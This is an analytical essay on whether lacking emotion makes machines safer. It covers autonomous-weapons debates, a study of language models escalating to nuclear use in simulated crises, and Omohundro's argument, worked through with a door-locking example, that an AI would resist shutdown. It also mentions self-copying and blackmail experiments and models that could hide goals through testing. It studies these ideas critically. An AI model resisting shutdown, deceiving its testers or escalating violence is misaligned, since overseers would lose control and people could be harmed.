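- automated targeting that hits more accurately
- less need to shoot back immediately in self-defence.

The working paper never mentions emotion. Its example of accuracy is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which American aircraft attacked in hundreds of sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. More accurate weapons can spare the people who live near a target, but humans chose this target, so the example supports better guidance but not letting a machine decide what to attack. The same is true of several other examples in the paper, such as radar that locates a mortar or software that searches hours of video.

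The last benefit on the list resembles Arkin's point that a robot can wait before firing. However, the officials blamed hasty shooting on danger and lack of time. Even a calm soldier under fire would have to shoot back quickly. American diplomats repeated the five benefits in a later statement to the talks, *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), again describing them as matters of precision, information and time.

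The argument about emotion comes mainly from individual scholars. Besides Arkin, the military lawyer Michael Schmitt made it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), a reply to Human Rights Watch. He agreed that emotions can restrain people but said they can also release people's worst instincts, citing Rwanda and the Balkans among his examples. These are doubtful examples of uncontrolled passion. Hatred and fear were certainly involved in the Rwandan genocide, but officials and militia leaders organised much of the killing.

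Schmitt and Human Rights Watch could both be right about what emotions do. Whether a robot without fear or pity would kill fewer people depends on how often fear makes soldiers kill and how often pity stops them, and neither side has measured that.

### Which arguments depend on emotion

The table separates the main arguments on both sides.

| Argument | Does it depend on a claim about emotion? |
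|---|---|
| **For:** robots can aim better and process more information | No |
| **For:** robots can wait before firing, because their owners can afford to lose them | No |
| **For:** robots will not kill out of fear or anger | Yes |
| **Against:** robots have no compassion to restrain them | Yes |
| **Against:** robots cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters | No |
| **Against:** nobody could fairly be held responsible for a robot's crimes | Only in explaining why the robot itself cannot be punished |
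| **Against:** it violates human dignity for a machine to decide to kill someone | Not necessarily |

In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, a prominent campaigner for a ban, doubted that a robot could reliably distinguish civilians from fighters or judge how much harm to civilians an attack could justify. He also complained that military researchers describe robots in human terms, which leads people to overestimate what the machines can do. This complaint also applies to the argument about fear, because praising a robot for staying calm makes it sound like a brave soldier, though a landmine that kills whoever steps on it has no fear or anger either.

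The *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) by CNAS, an American think tank, argued that a ban based on the current state of technology makes little sense because the technology may improve. This is a good argument against a permanent ban justified solely by today's poor sensors. But it gives no reason to use the weapons before the technology improves, and better sensors would not settle how many civilian deaths a military target is worth.

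In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers if the machine had learned to make choices they could not predict, or the commander if his orders did not determine what it attacked. He thought the machine could not be held responsible either, because punishment requires suffering and a machine cannot suffer.

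Arkin's answer is that a human being must always take responsibility. This works if the commander knew the risk, because people are routinely held responsible for dangers they choose to create. An owner who lets a savage dog loose in a park is responsible if it bites someone, even though he could not predict whom. Arkin's answer works less well if engineers assured the commander that the aircraft would recognise a surrender. Investigators might then blame the engineers, but if everyone had taken reasonable care, Sparrow's problem would remain.

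Human Rights Watch said in the 2025 report that the dignity objection would apply even if autonomous weapons "could feasibly make no errors in outcomes". In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow conceded that the ethical case for these weapons is stronger than critics usually admit, at least in restricted settings, but argued that using them to kill people may fail to respect those people's humanity. One difficulty for the objection is that artillery crews also kill people they never see. A defender can answer that the crews at least know they are trying to kill human beings. If knowing this is enough for respect, compassion is unnecessary, but if respect also requires feeling how serious the decision is, the dignity objection depends on emotion.

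### Roff's objection to the argument from fearlessness

In *Ethical Robots on the Battlefield?* (2017), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the researcher Heather Roff argued against a philosopher who thought robot soldiers could easily be more ethical than people because they judge faster and feel no fear. Roff replied that even the most advanced AI systems were about as intelligent as an ant, and that no machine could identify the right action when people had been arguing about it for over two thousand years. The ant comparison is now badly out of date, since language models can discuss the ethics of an air strike in detail. But people still disagree about what is right, so it remains hard to say when a machine has judged correctly.

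Roff also thought that Arkin and others had been unfair to the troops in the Army's Iraq survey. About 90% had not reported mistreating civilians, although they were fighting insurgents who hid among the population. This usefully corrects the idea that soldiers usually lose control, though a robot might still do better. Roff got one figure backwards. She correctly listed that 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, but then wrote that 53% of the troops agreed.

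Roff's best point is against the claim that robots would not commit rape. She pointed out that armed groups also use rape as a political and military tactic. A machine that learned from data that rape was effective for punishing people or binding a unit together might use it too, and would feel no remorse. Lacking lust would not make such a machine safe unless its designers also forbade it to use rape.

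### The UN talks in late 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Support for a treaty grew during 2026. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number of states ready to negotiate from an existing draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March.

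The convention's review conference nevertheless ended on 21 November without agreement to negotiate a treaty. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and only afterwards will the states decide whether it should be legally binding.

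Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a dispute about law. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary rules. Most participating governments replied that those laws were not designed for automated targeting. The Red Cross again called for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. A government could want such control because people feel compassion, can be punished in court, or may notice a mistake, so states can support it without agreeing about the role of emotion.

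Campaigners can still seek negotiations without consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the coalition that began work in 2013, had pointed out in August that a majority of the convention's members, 65 or more, could call a negotiating conference. According to Jurist, the coalition counted 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. Some of these states may be outside the convention or unwilling to oppose the major military powers, and a treaty would not bind Russia and the United States if they refused to join.

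### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The debate has produced few tests of how an unemotional machine would behave in a war. Payne (2026) provides some indirect evidence in *AI Arms and Influence*, in which he had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

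On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted what the other would do, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one and told only the model that had made the choice.

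The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that were concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most accommodating option they chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they did 45 times, or 6.9% of the time. The table shows how often each model reached each level of nuclear escalation, and how often it won.

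| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | 64% | 86% | 79% |
| Reached the level of threatening cities | 36% | 64% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 14% | 0% | 7% |
| Won, in games with no deadline | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Won, in games with a deadline | 75% | 33% | 38% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident pushed its choice higher. Gemini reached it once, on purpose.

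Accounts of the study disagree about what its most quoted figure, 95%, measures. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The headline of the university's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to nuclear signalling, which includes threats and alerts, but the release later quotes Payne applying it to tactical nuclear use.

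Both figures appear in Payne's main text, and both can be correct, because 95% is 20 games out of 21. Both sides signalled in 20 games. The appendix has no game-by-game list to confirm the figure for tactical use, but the other results are consistent with it. GPT-5.2 never went beyond signalling when it played itself, so at most 20 games could have involved tactical weapons. The tactical-use figure includes games in which only one side used them. Payne's percentages imply that 32 of the 42 sides, or 76%, used them. Some of these strikes may have been accidents, since his totals include accidental escalation.

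### Deadlines, fear and the limits of role-play

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game, the side holding more territory after 15 turns would win a set of mineral deposits. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. A person might do this in desperation, but the model's written reasoning reads like a calculation. Payne acknowledges he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the scenarios, some of which also threatened a nuclear attack or the overthrow of the government.

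Payne suggests that the models may have used nuclear weapons so readily because they lack human fear. He thinks intense fear influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If so, fear can have the opposite effect from the one Arkin worried about, because a leader who fears nuclear war may look harder for a way out. Payne also considers another explanation, that human restraint looks stronger than it is because no crisis has yet tested it severely enough.

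The rules of the game may explain much of the result. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. In one scenario the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered". Conceding was a poor strategy, and nobody would die if a model guessed wrong. Human players might also have used nuclear weapons under these rules. Payne did not test any, but he cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

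Payne also warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and newer models have since replaced the three he tested. He told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that militaries already use such models for advice. An adviser that treats every concession as a defeat could be dangerous even if a human makes the final decision.

If none of the models feels fear, a lack of fear cannot explain why they behaved so differently. Claude used nuclear weapons against its own copy by the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without using any. The difference may come from their training or the scenarios they played. Payne suspects that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, and that this training worked until a deadline made restraint look like certain defeat.

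## Rational agents, drives and the danger of a calm machine

Before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike on the last turn of Payne's war game, it compared the danger of the strike with the certainty of losing. The standard model of such choices in economics and AI research is the rational agent, which takes the action with the highest expected value by its own goals. The model does not include anger or fear. Some writers conclude that a machine that chooses this way would have no reason to seize power, while others conclude that almost any goal would give it a reason to do so.

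### How a rational agent chooses

A rational agent needs a list of possible actions, an estimate of how likely each outcome is if it takes a given action, and a number for how much it values each outcome. It multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the results:

Expected value of action *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and V(*o*) is the value of that outcome to the agent. Economists call V a utility function.

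Suppose a program chooses routes for a delivery van and values only parcels that arrive on time. The main road always gets 16 parcels there on time. A short cut past a school gets 20 there on the 80% of days when the street is clear, and 5 on the days when children are crossing. The short cut has an expected value of (0.8 × 20) + (0.2 × 5) = 17, so the program takes it. It does so without impatience, but it counts the children only as a delay. The risk of hitting a child would affect its choice only if someone had included that risk in its value function.

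An agent that fitted this model exactly could not show akrasia, because it would always take the action it rated best. But V can be anything in the model. As in Hume's account, reasoning finds the means to an end that something else supplies.

### Cold War rationality

*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (Erickson, Klein and colleagues, 2013) traces how this picture of rationality took hold among American social scientists and military strategists after the Second World War. Earlier thinkers had usually valued judgment and regarded calculation by fixed rules as work for badly paid clerks. The Cold War theorists disagreed about a great deal, but nearly all assumed that rationality consisted of rules, preferably ones a machine could follow.

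They applied the idea at home as well as to nuclear war. In 1952 Merrill Flood, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the military, asked his three teenage children to bid for a babysitting job that would go to whoever asked for the least money. He let them cooperate to get a better deal, but after a week they had not agreed, and the winning bid was 90 cents. Flood calculated that this was grossly irrational, and compared their mistake to that of warring nations that cannot bring themselves to split the difference.

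This resembles the Remedy claim that people with less passion would do less wrong. Goederle (2016), in *Erickson et al.: How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, describes two decades of work on formal decision-making as an attempt to protect the West from the consequences of an irrational decision. Erickson and colleagues list emotional outbursts among the problems the theorists struggled to fit into their rules. But the same list includes indecision and dissent, and the theorists also feared that a war could start by accident or misunderstanding. They did not expect rational people to be kind either, and one suggestion was to teach people to act "in a spirit of calmly aggressive selfishness".

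Fear of emotion was at most one reason for the success of these ideas. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, where some of the book's research took place, also mentions lavish funding, new institutions and the threat of human annihilation. Van Dongen (2014), in *The historical contingency of rationality*, thinks the book does not fully explain the ideas' success. He hypothesizes that military and political leaders liked the ideas because their early conclusions were hawkish.

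Some psychologists doubted at the time that people would choose rationally in a real crisis. According to Goederle, Irving Janis used groupthink to explain how emotions interfere with correct choices, and Charles Osgood proposed that the superpowers reduce tension through small, reciprocated steps. By the late 1970s researchers had found a wide gap between the formal rules of rational choice and how people decide. The rules then lost much of their credibility as a description of people, but they still described the machines many researchers hoped to build.

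### The argument that machines have no drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a particular human desire. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he wrote that takeover stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and argues that the goal has to come from somewhere else. He attributes human despots and psychopathic killers to certain testosterone-sensitive circuits that natural selection shaped in the primate brain, and argues that engineers have no need to build those circuits into a machine.

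The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argued that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Animals evolved a survival instinct because those without one left fewer descendants, but AI systems did not go through natural selection. They added that orangutans and elephants are highly intelligent, yet in both species the males fight over access to mates and the females do not seek dominance. They inferred that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

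In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, Boudry (2026) returned to the subject with the computer in the film *2001*, which pleads for its life as an astronaut disconnects it. A possible weakness in the argument is that developers also select, keeping the systems that perform well and discarding the rest. This selection would favour whatever sells or scores well, which could include ruthlessness in some markets and obedience in others. *The Selfish Machine* examines how far natural selection can help explain the development of advanced AI.

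The no-drives argument resembles the Design claim that an agent with no passion would be safer than a human, but it does not depend on the idea that passion overrides people's better judgment. A despot may plan his rise for 20 years, never lose his temper and think he deserves to rule. On Pinker's account, his bad goal came from evolution, and he reasoned well about how to achieve it.

Pinker, Zador and LeCun also do not say that a machine is safe just because it has no drive to dominate. Pinker expects engineers to add safeguards and to test each system as they develop it. Zador and LeCun say that people will almost certainly use AI as a weapon. An army of robots with no wish to dominate anyone could still conquer a country for the person who commanded it.

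### Omohundro's chess robot

In March 2008, Ronald Arkin spoke about military robots at an AI conference in Memphis and ended by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Another speaker, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, replied that even chess machines could do harm. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the published transcript, he predicts that unless its designers were very careful, a powerful chess robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

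Omohundro first gives a reason to expect advanced machines to become rational agents. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying for journeys without ending up better off by her own standards. A theorem in economics shows that an agent can avoid all such losses only if it behaves as though maximising expected value. Omohundro infers that a machine able to redesign itself would remove its inconsistencies. But an inconsistent agent loses little if nobody exploits it, and Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that becoming consistent also takes effort.

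Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, points out that the chess robot could use more computing power to search for moves, and money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Breaking into computers and robbing banks would therefore serve its goal. It would resist an owner who tried to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, keeping their present goals and gaining resources. Even an agent whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep rechecking that it had made 32, as long as it gave up nothing it cared about by doing so. But Bostrom acknowledges that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that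 lacks cheap technology or faces equally powerful rivals.

Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", which makes the dispute with Pinker look more direct than it is. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines them as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge that willpower might sometimes resist. He observes that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, though most people have good reason to do it. Pinker, Zador and LeCun could be right that a machine would feel no urge to dominate, but it might still calmly take control of a power station because it had a good reason to.

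Omohundro compares the chess robot to a human sociopath. He cites estimates that sociopaths make up 4% of the population but more than half of those convicted of serious crimes. The comparison applies the cold-agent view to a machine, but the crime figures are weak evidence for that view because sociopaths also have tempers. The robot would share only their lack of concern for others, and would rob a bank only if doing so helped it play more chess.

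Omohundro also considered whether something like a feeling could restrain the machine. Designers might, for instance, give it a revulsion against altering its own program. He thought the machine would treat the revulsion as an obstacle and try to get around it, perhaps by building a second program to make the changes. Designers could make it feel the same revulsion at using a substitute, but he expected it to find other ways around the restriction.

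A rational agent might even have a reason to want revenge. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent could deter its rivals by changing its own goals so that it valued retaliation, even when retaliating would harm the agent itself, and then showing them the change. Arkin wanted to keep revenge out of robots because angry soldiers commit crimes, but on Shulman's reasoning a machine could adopt it without ever having been angry.

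### When avoiding shutdown pays

Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to avoid being shut down, because it cannot play when it is off.

Suppose the robot values only the games it wins, and would win 1,000 more if it kept running. Its owner plans to unplug it tonight, but there is a 10% chance she will forget. The robot could lock the door to the room where the plug is, which would raise its overall chance of staying on to 50%.

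| Action | Chance of staying on | Wins if it stays on | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Lock the door | 50% | 1,000 | 500 |

The robot locks the door, although it has no fear of death and no wish to control its owner. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The robot's picture of the world has to include its owner, the plug and itself. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions it searches. This is a good reason not to fear an ordinary chess program, but language models can already reason about their own shutdown.
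- Its goal has to concern the future. If it valued only the game it was playing, tomorrow's wins would be worth nothing to it.
- It has to care who wins. Suppose it valued wins by any program, and its owner would replace it with one that would win 1,500 games. Doing nothing would then be worth 1,450 and locking the door only 1,250.
- Nothing in its values can count heavily against resisting. If locking the door carried a penalty of more than 400 points, it would do nothing. But with 10,000 wins at stake, the penalty would have to exceed 4,000.
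- Resistance has to work. If the robot's chance of staying on were still 10% with the door locked, it would gain nothing by locking it.
- The robot has to choose by expected value whenever the question comes up.

As a remedy, Omohundro wants designers to give machines cooperative goals, and societies to build laws and enforcement for them like those that restrain human sociopaths. The details matter because a fixed penalty, like the one in the example, may be large enough for one situation but too small for another. An absolute ban on resisting would avoid that problem, but designers would have to define "resisting" well enough to cover everything the machine might think of.

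Bostrom warns against relying on good behaviour that serves some other goal. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people for years because they maintain its hardware. If it then concluded that it could calculate more digits without them, it would turn on them at once. This weakens Pinker's reassurance about testing, because the machine could pass every test until its situation changed.

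Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, thinks the argument already applies to chatbots. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), he says that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The article describes an experiment behind one such story, in which the chatbot was told to pursue its goal at all costs and how it might copy itself onto a new server. A chatbot that did so might have worked out that it needed to survive, or might simply have acted on a strong hint in its instructions. Experiments in which models resorted to blackmail raise similar questions about whether the setup prompted the behaviour.

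### Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

Bostrom and Pinker draw different conclusions from nearly the same premise. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis states that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, and Pinker claims that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence". Pinker infers that a machine need not want to dominate people, while Bostrom infers that it need not care about them. Both inferences are sound, but neither shows what a machine that people actually build would want.

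Pinker gave a separate answer to the paperclip scenario in *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He finds it absurd that a machine could be brilliant enough to rearrange matter, yet stupid enough to misunderstand a request for paperclips. But Bostrom's machine could understand exactly what people had meant and still pursue the goal it has. Pinker himself insists that being smart is different from wanting something. His doubt that engineers would hand such power to an untested machine is more convincing.

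The simplest argument for the orthogonality thesis comes from Hume's theory of motivation. If beliefs alone never move anyone to act, a machine could learn every truth, including every moral truth, without changing its goals. *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of the thesis, sets out the moral rationalist's objection that some moral facts may motivate anyone who grasps them, so a sufficiently intelligent being would discover those facts and act morally.

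Bostrom tries to do without Hume. He gives three ways in which the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate:

1. The machine could have other desires strong enough to outweigh whatever those beliefs motivate it to do.
2. It could be extremely intelligent and never acquire the beliefs in question.
3. Its design could be so alien that nothing in it corresponded to a human belief or desire.

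He also defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony on Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Monday. Such a man may be irrational but could still be excellent at planning, and an agent that plans well enough could be dangerous whether or not philosophers would call it rational.

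*The domain of orthogonality* replies that self-motivating moral truths would still rule out much of the range of minds that Bostrom considers possible. A defender of this reply could add that it would be strange for a superhuman intelligence to miss moral truths when it could discover nearly everything else. If so, Bostrom's second way is least convincing for the most intelligent machines, which worry him most.

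Psychopaths who know the rules and break them seem to count against the rationalist, unless, as Levy suggested, they know only what other people consider wrong. A language model that had learned human moral opinion from text could also know only this. If so, the rationalist must hope that the model will go from predicting what people condemn to understanding why it is wrong, and nobody has shown that greater intelligence ensures this.

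### Which parts of the passion-over-reason view these authors accept

None of these authors argues that wrongdoers know better or that passion breaks their self-control, so they take no position on Knowledge or Lapse. The table gives their positions on the other two claims. The middle column is inferred from what they wrote about human motives.

| Author | Remedy: less passion, less wrongdoing | Design: a machine without passion would be safer |
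|---|---|---|
| Pinker | Partly implied, for the desire to dominate | Partly accepted, but he also relies on safeguards and testing |
| Zador and LeCun | Partly implied, for the same desire | Accepted for takeover by machines, not for harm by the people who command them |
| Omohundro | No position | Rejected, unless designers also give the machine cooperative goals |
| Bostrom | No position | Rejected as a general rule, since safety depends on the final goal |

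Pinker disagrees with Omohundro and Bostrom about what would replace human passions in a machine. He expects engineers to choose a sensible goal and take precautions. Omohundro and Bostrom think a goal that looks harmless will probably leave out something people care about, as the van's goal left out the children.

### Failure without a consistent goal

The chess robot is dangerous because it pursues one goal consistently. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, doubts that very intelligent machines would be so consistent. He argues that acting only in pursuit of a well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint, and that it should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex. His "hot mess theory of intelligence" holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be.

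His first evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, well-known humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are only impressions, and a commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the survey's questions mixed at least two ideas of coherence. Another commenter thinks Google is probably less coherent, though more capable, than when it had fewer than ten employees.

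That example also shows why incoherence may not be reassuring. A large company whose departments work against one another can still put a small shop out of business. A critic on the forum page for *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argued that a powerful agent need not be more coherent than people to harm them. *Notes on “the hot mess theory of AI misalignment”* proposes asking instead how much a system influences its surroundings.

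Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that included Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 milligrams, and researchers repeatedly ask three models for it.

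| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 6 or 14, equally often | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 12 or 16, equally often | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |

The last column shows what Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence. The first model is consistently wrong, like an agent with the wrong goal. The second model's answers average out to the correct one, although each answer is wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the team used a probability-based version of the same split.

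They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. When the team compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still more inconsistent, though about equally accurate, so the pattern does not seem to arise only because hard questions take longer. This does not prove that length causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer when an attempt has already gone wrong. Setting a larger reasoning budget made most of the models slightly more consistent.

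Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias shrank faster than variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to move there reliably.

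In an example directly relevant to the chess robot, the team repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about disconnection, and it answered differently almost every time. A model like this has no settled policy of resisting shutdown, but if it were controlling real equipment, resisting once could be enough to cause harm.

These failures resemble akrasia in that the model has the same abilities each time but only sometimes does the right thing, though passion isn't needed to explain them. Hägele and colleagues suggest that small variations build up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them. Averaging many answers reduces the variance, and for o4-mini it fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. This works for exam questions but not for most actions, such as bank transfers, because a program can't carry them out many times and average the results.

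The team expects from these results that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a bad goal consistently. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the team's measure cannot support this conclusion. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a model that almost never errs still scores as highly incoherent if its bias is even smaller than its tiny variance. A rock counts as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. The critic adds that the "Hot Mess" paper nearly rules out, by assumption, models that hide a bad goal. A model that answered every test question correctly while waiting for a chance to pursue such a goal would show no bias.

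Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a limit that matters more for Omohundro's argument. Their tasks had clear right answers, so the training goal was practically the same as the intended one. They worry that when these goals differ, the difference will come to dominate. As models improve, they should make fewer random errors and learn their training goal more exactly, but neither improvement corrects a badly specified goal. Many researchers have therefore tried to have machines infer people's preferences from their behavior.

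## Learning human values from people who act badly

Value learning uses what people do or say to infer what they want, so that an AI can pursue it. One common method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goals that would explain a person's actions. Bad behaviour makes this difficult. When a father shouts at his children, the AI has to infer whether he wants to shout or is acting against what he wants. If it gets this wrong, it may help him do something he will regret.

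The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants machines to learn human preferences, but he acknowledges that people's actions do not always show what they truly prefer. In a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he explains that humans are "irrational, inconsistent, weak willed, and computationally limited". Of these faults, only being "weak willed" refers to akrasia. His example is a chess player who loses without meaning to, which is a failure of calculation. Russell also asks what robots should learn from people who enjoy the suffering of others, a trait that weakness of will does not explain.

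### The noisy-choice model

Many methods assume that people tend to choose what they value most but make random errors. In the standard formula, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(*a*) = e^(β × V(*a*)) / Σ e^(β × V(*b*))

- P(*a*) is the probability that the person chooses action *a*.
- V(*a*) is how much the person values that action, including its consequences.
- β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the more valuable action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option.
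- e is the constant 2.718…, and Σ adds up the terms for every available action *b*, including *a*.

With only two options, the formula reduces to a simpler one, where ln is the natural logarithm:

ln(P(*a*) / P(*b*)) = β × (V(*a*) − V(*b*))

Suppose β is 1 and a father shouts at his family in 20% of quarrels. Since ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, his inferred value for shouting is 1.39 points lower than for keeping his temper, and his shouting counts as an error. If an accountant embezzles at 80% of his chances, ln(0.8/0.2) = +1.39, so his inferred value for embezzling is 1.39 points higher than for honesty, and leaving the money alone counts as an error. An assistant that acted on these values would help the father stay calm and the accountant steal.

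Those conclusions may be correct, but they rest only on how often the father shouts. If he shouted in 60% of quarrels, the formula would imply that he preferred shouting, however much he regretted it. The formula also ignores anger, treating his outbursts as random slips although they may happen mostly when he is tired or someone has insulted him.

The size of the preference is uncertain too. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in models of this kind, behaviour depends only on value multiplied by β. A father who cares a lot about staying calm but is erratic can therefore behave exactly like one who cares less but is steadier.

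Suppose that something besides a person's values, such as temper or temptation, pushes him towards an act. We can add this bias to the right-hand side of the two-option formula. The table shows several explanations of the same behaviour, all with β kept at 1.

| Person | Explanation | Value of bad act minus good act | Bias towards bad act | Total | Chance of bad act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father | Dislikes shouting, slips at random | −1.39 | 0 | −1.39 | 20% |
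| Father | Hates shouting, has a bad temper | −3.00 | +1.61 | −1.39 | 20% |
| Father | Likes shouting, is usually too shy | +1.00 | −2.39 | −1.39 | 20% |
| Accountant | Prefers stealing, slips at random | +1.39 | 0 | +1.39 | 80% |
| Accountant | Prefers honesty, gives in to temptation | −2.00 | +3.39 | +1.39 | 80% |

All the explanations of the father's behaviour fit equally well, as do both explanations of the accountant's. Watching another thousand quarrels would confirm the 20% figure but wouldn't show whether the father is a loving man with a temper or a shy bully.

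### Temptation as a matter of timing

One way forward is to describe the bias more precisely. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program that treats lapses as random errors could predict this person's smoking well and still be wrong about what they value.

They modelled such lapses with hyperbolic discounting, in which people divide the value of a future reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures how impatient the person is. With *k* at 1 and *d* in days, $110 tomorrow feels like $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23, so he prefers to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, he changes his mind and takes the $100.

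The same thing can happen on a walk to lunch. Suppose Alice values a meal at a vegetarian cafe at 9 and a doughnut at 5. The cafe is six steps away, and her route passes the doughnut shop after four. At the start, the cafe feels worth 9/7, or about 1.3, and the doughnut 5/5, or 1, so she sets off for the cafe. At the shop door, the doughnut feels worth 5 and the cafe 9/3, or 3, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call an agent like Alice "Naive" because she does not foresee that she will change her mind. Their "Sophisticated" agent, Beth, does foresee it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

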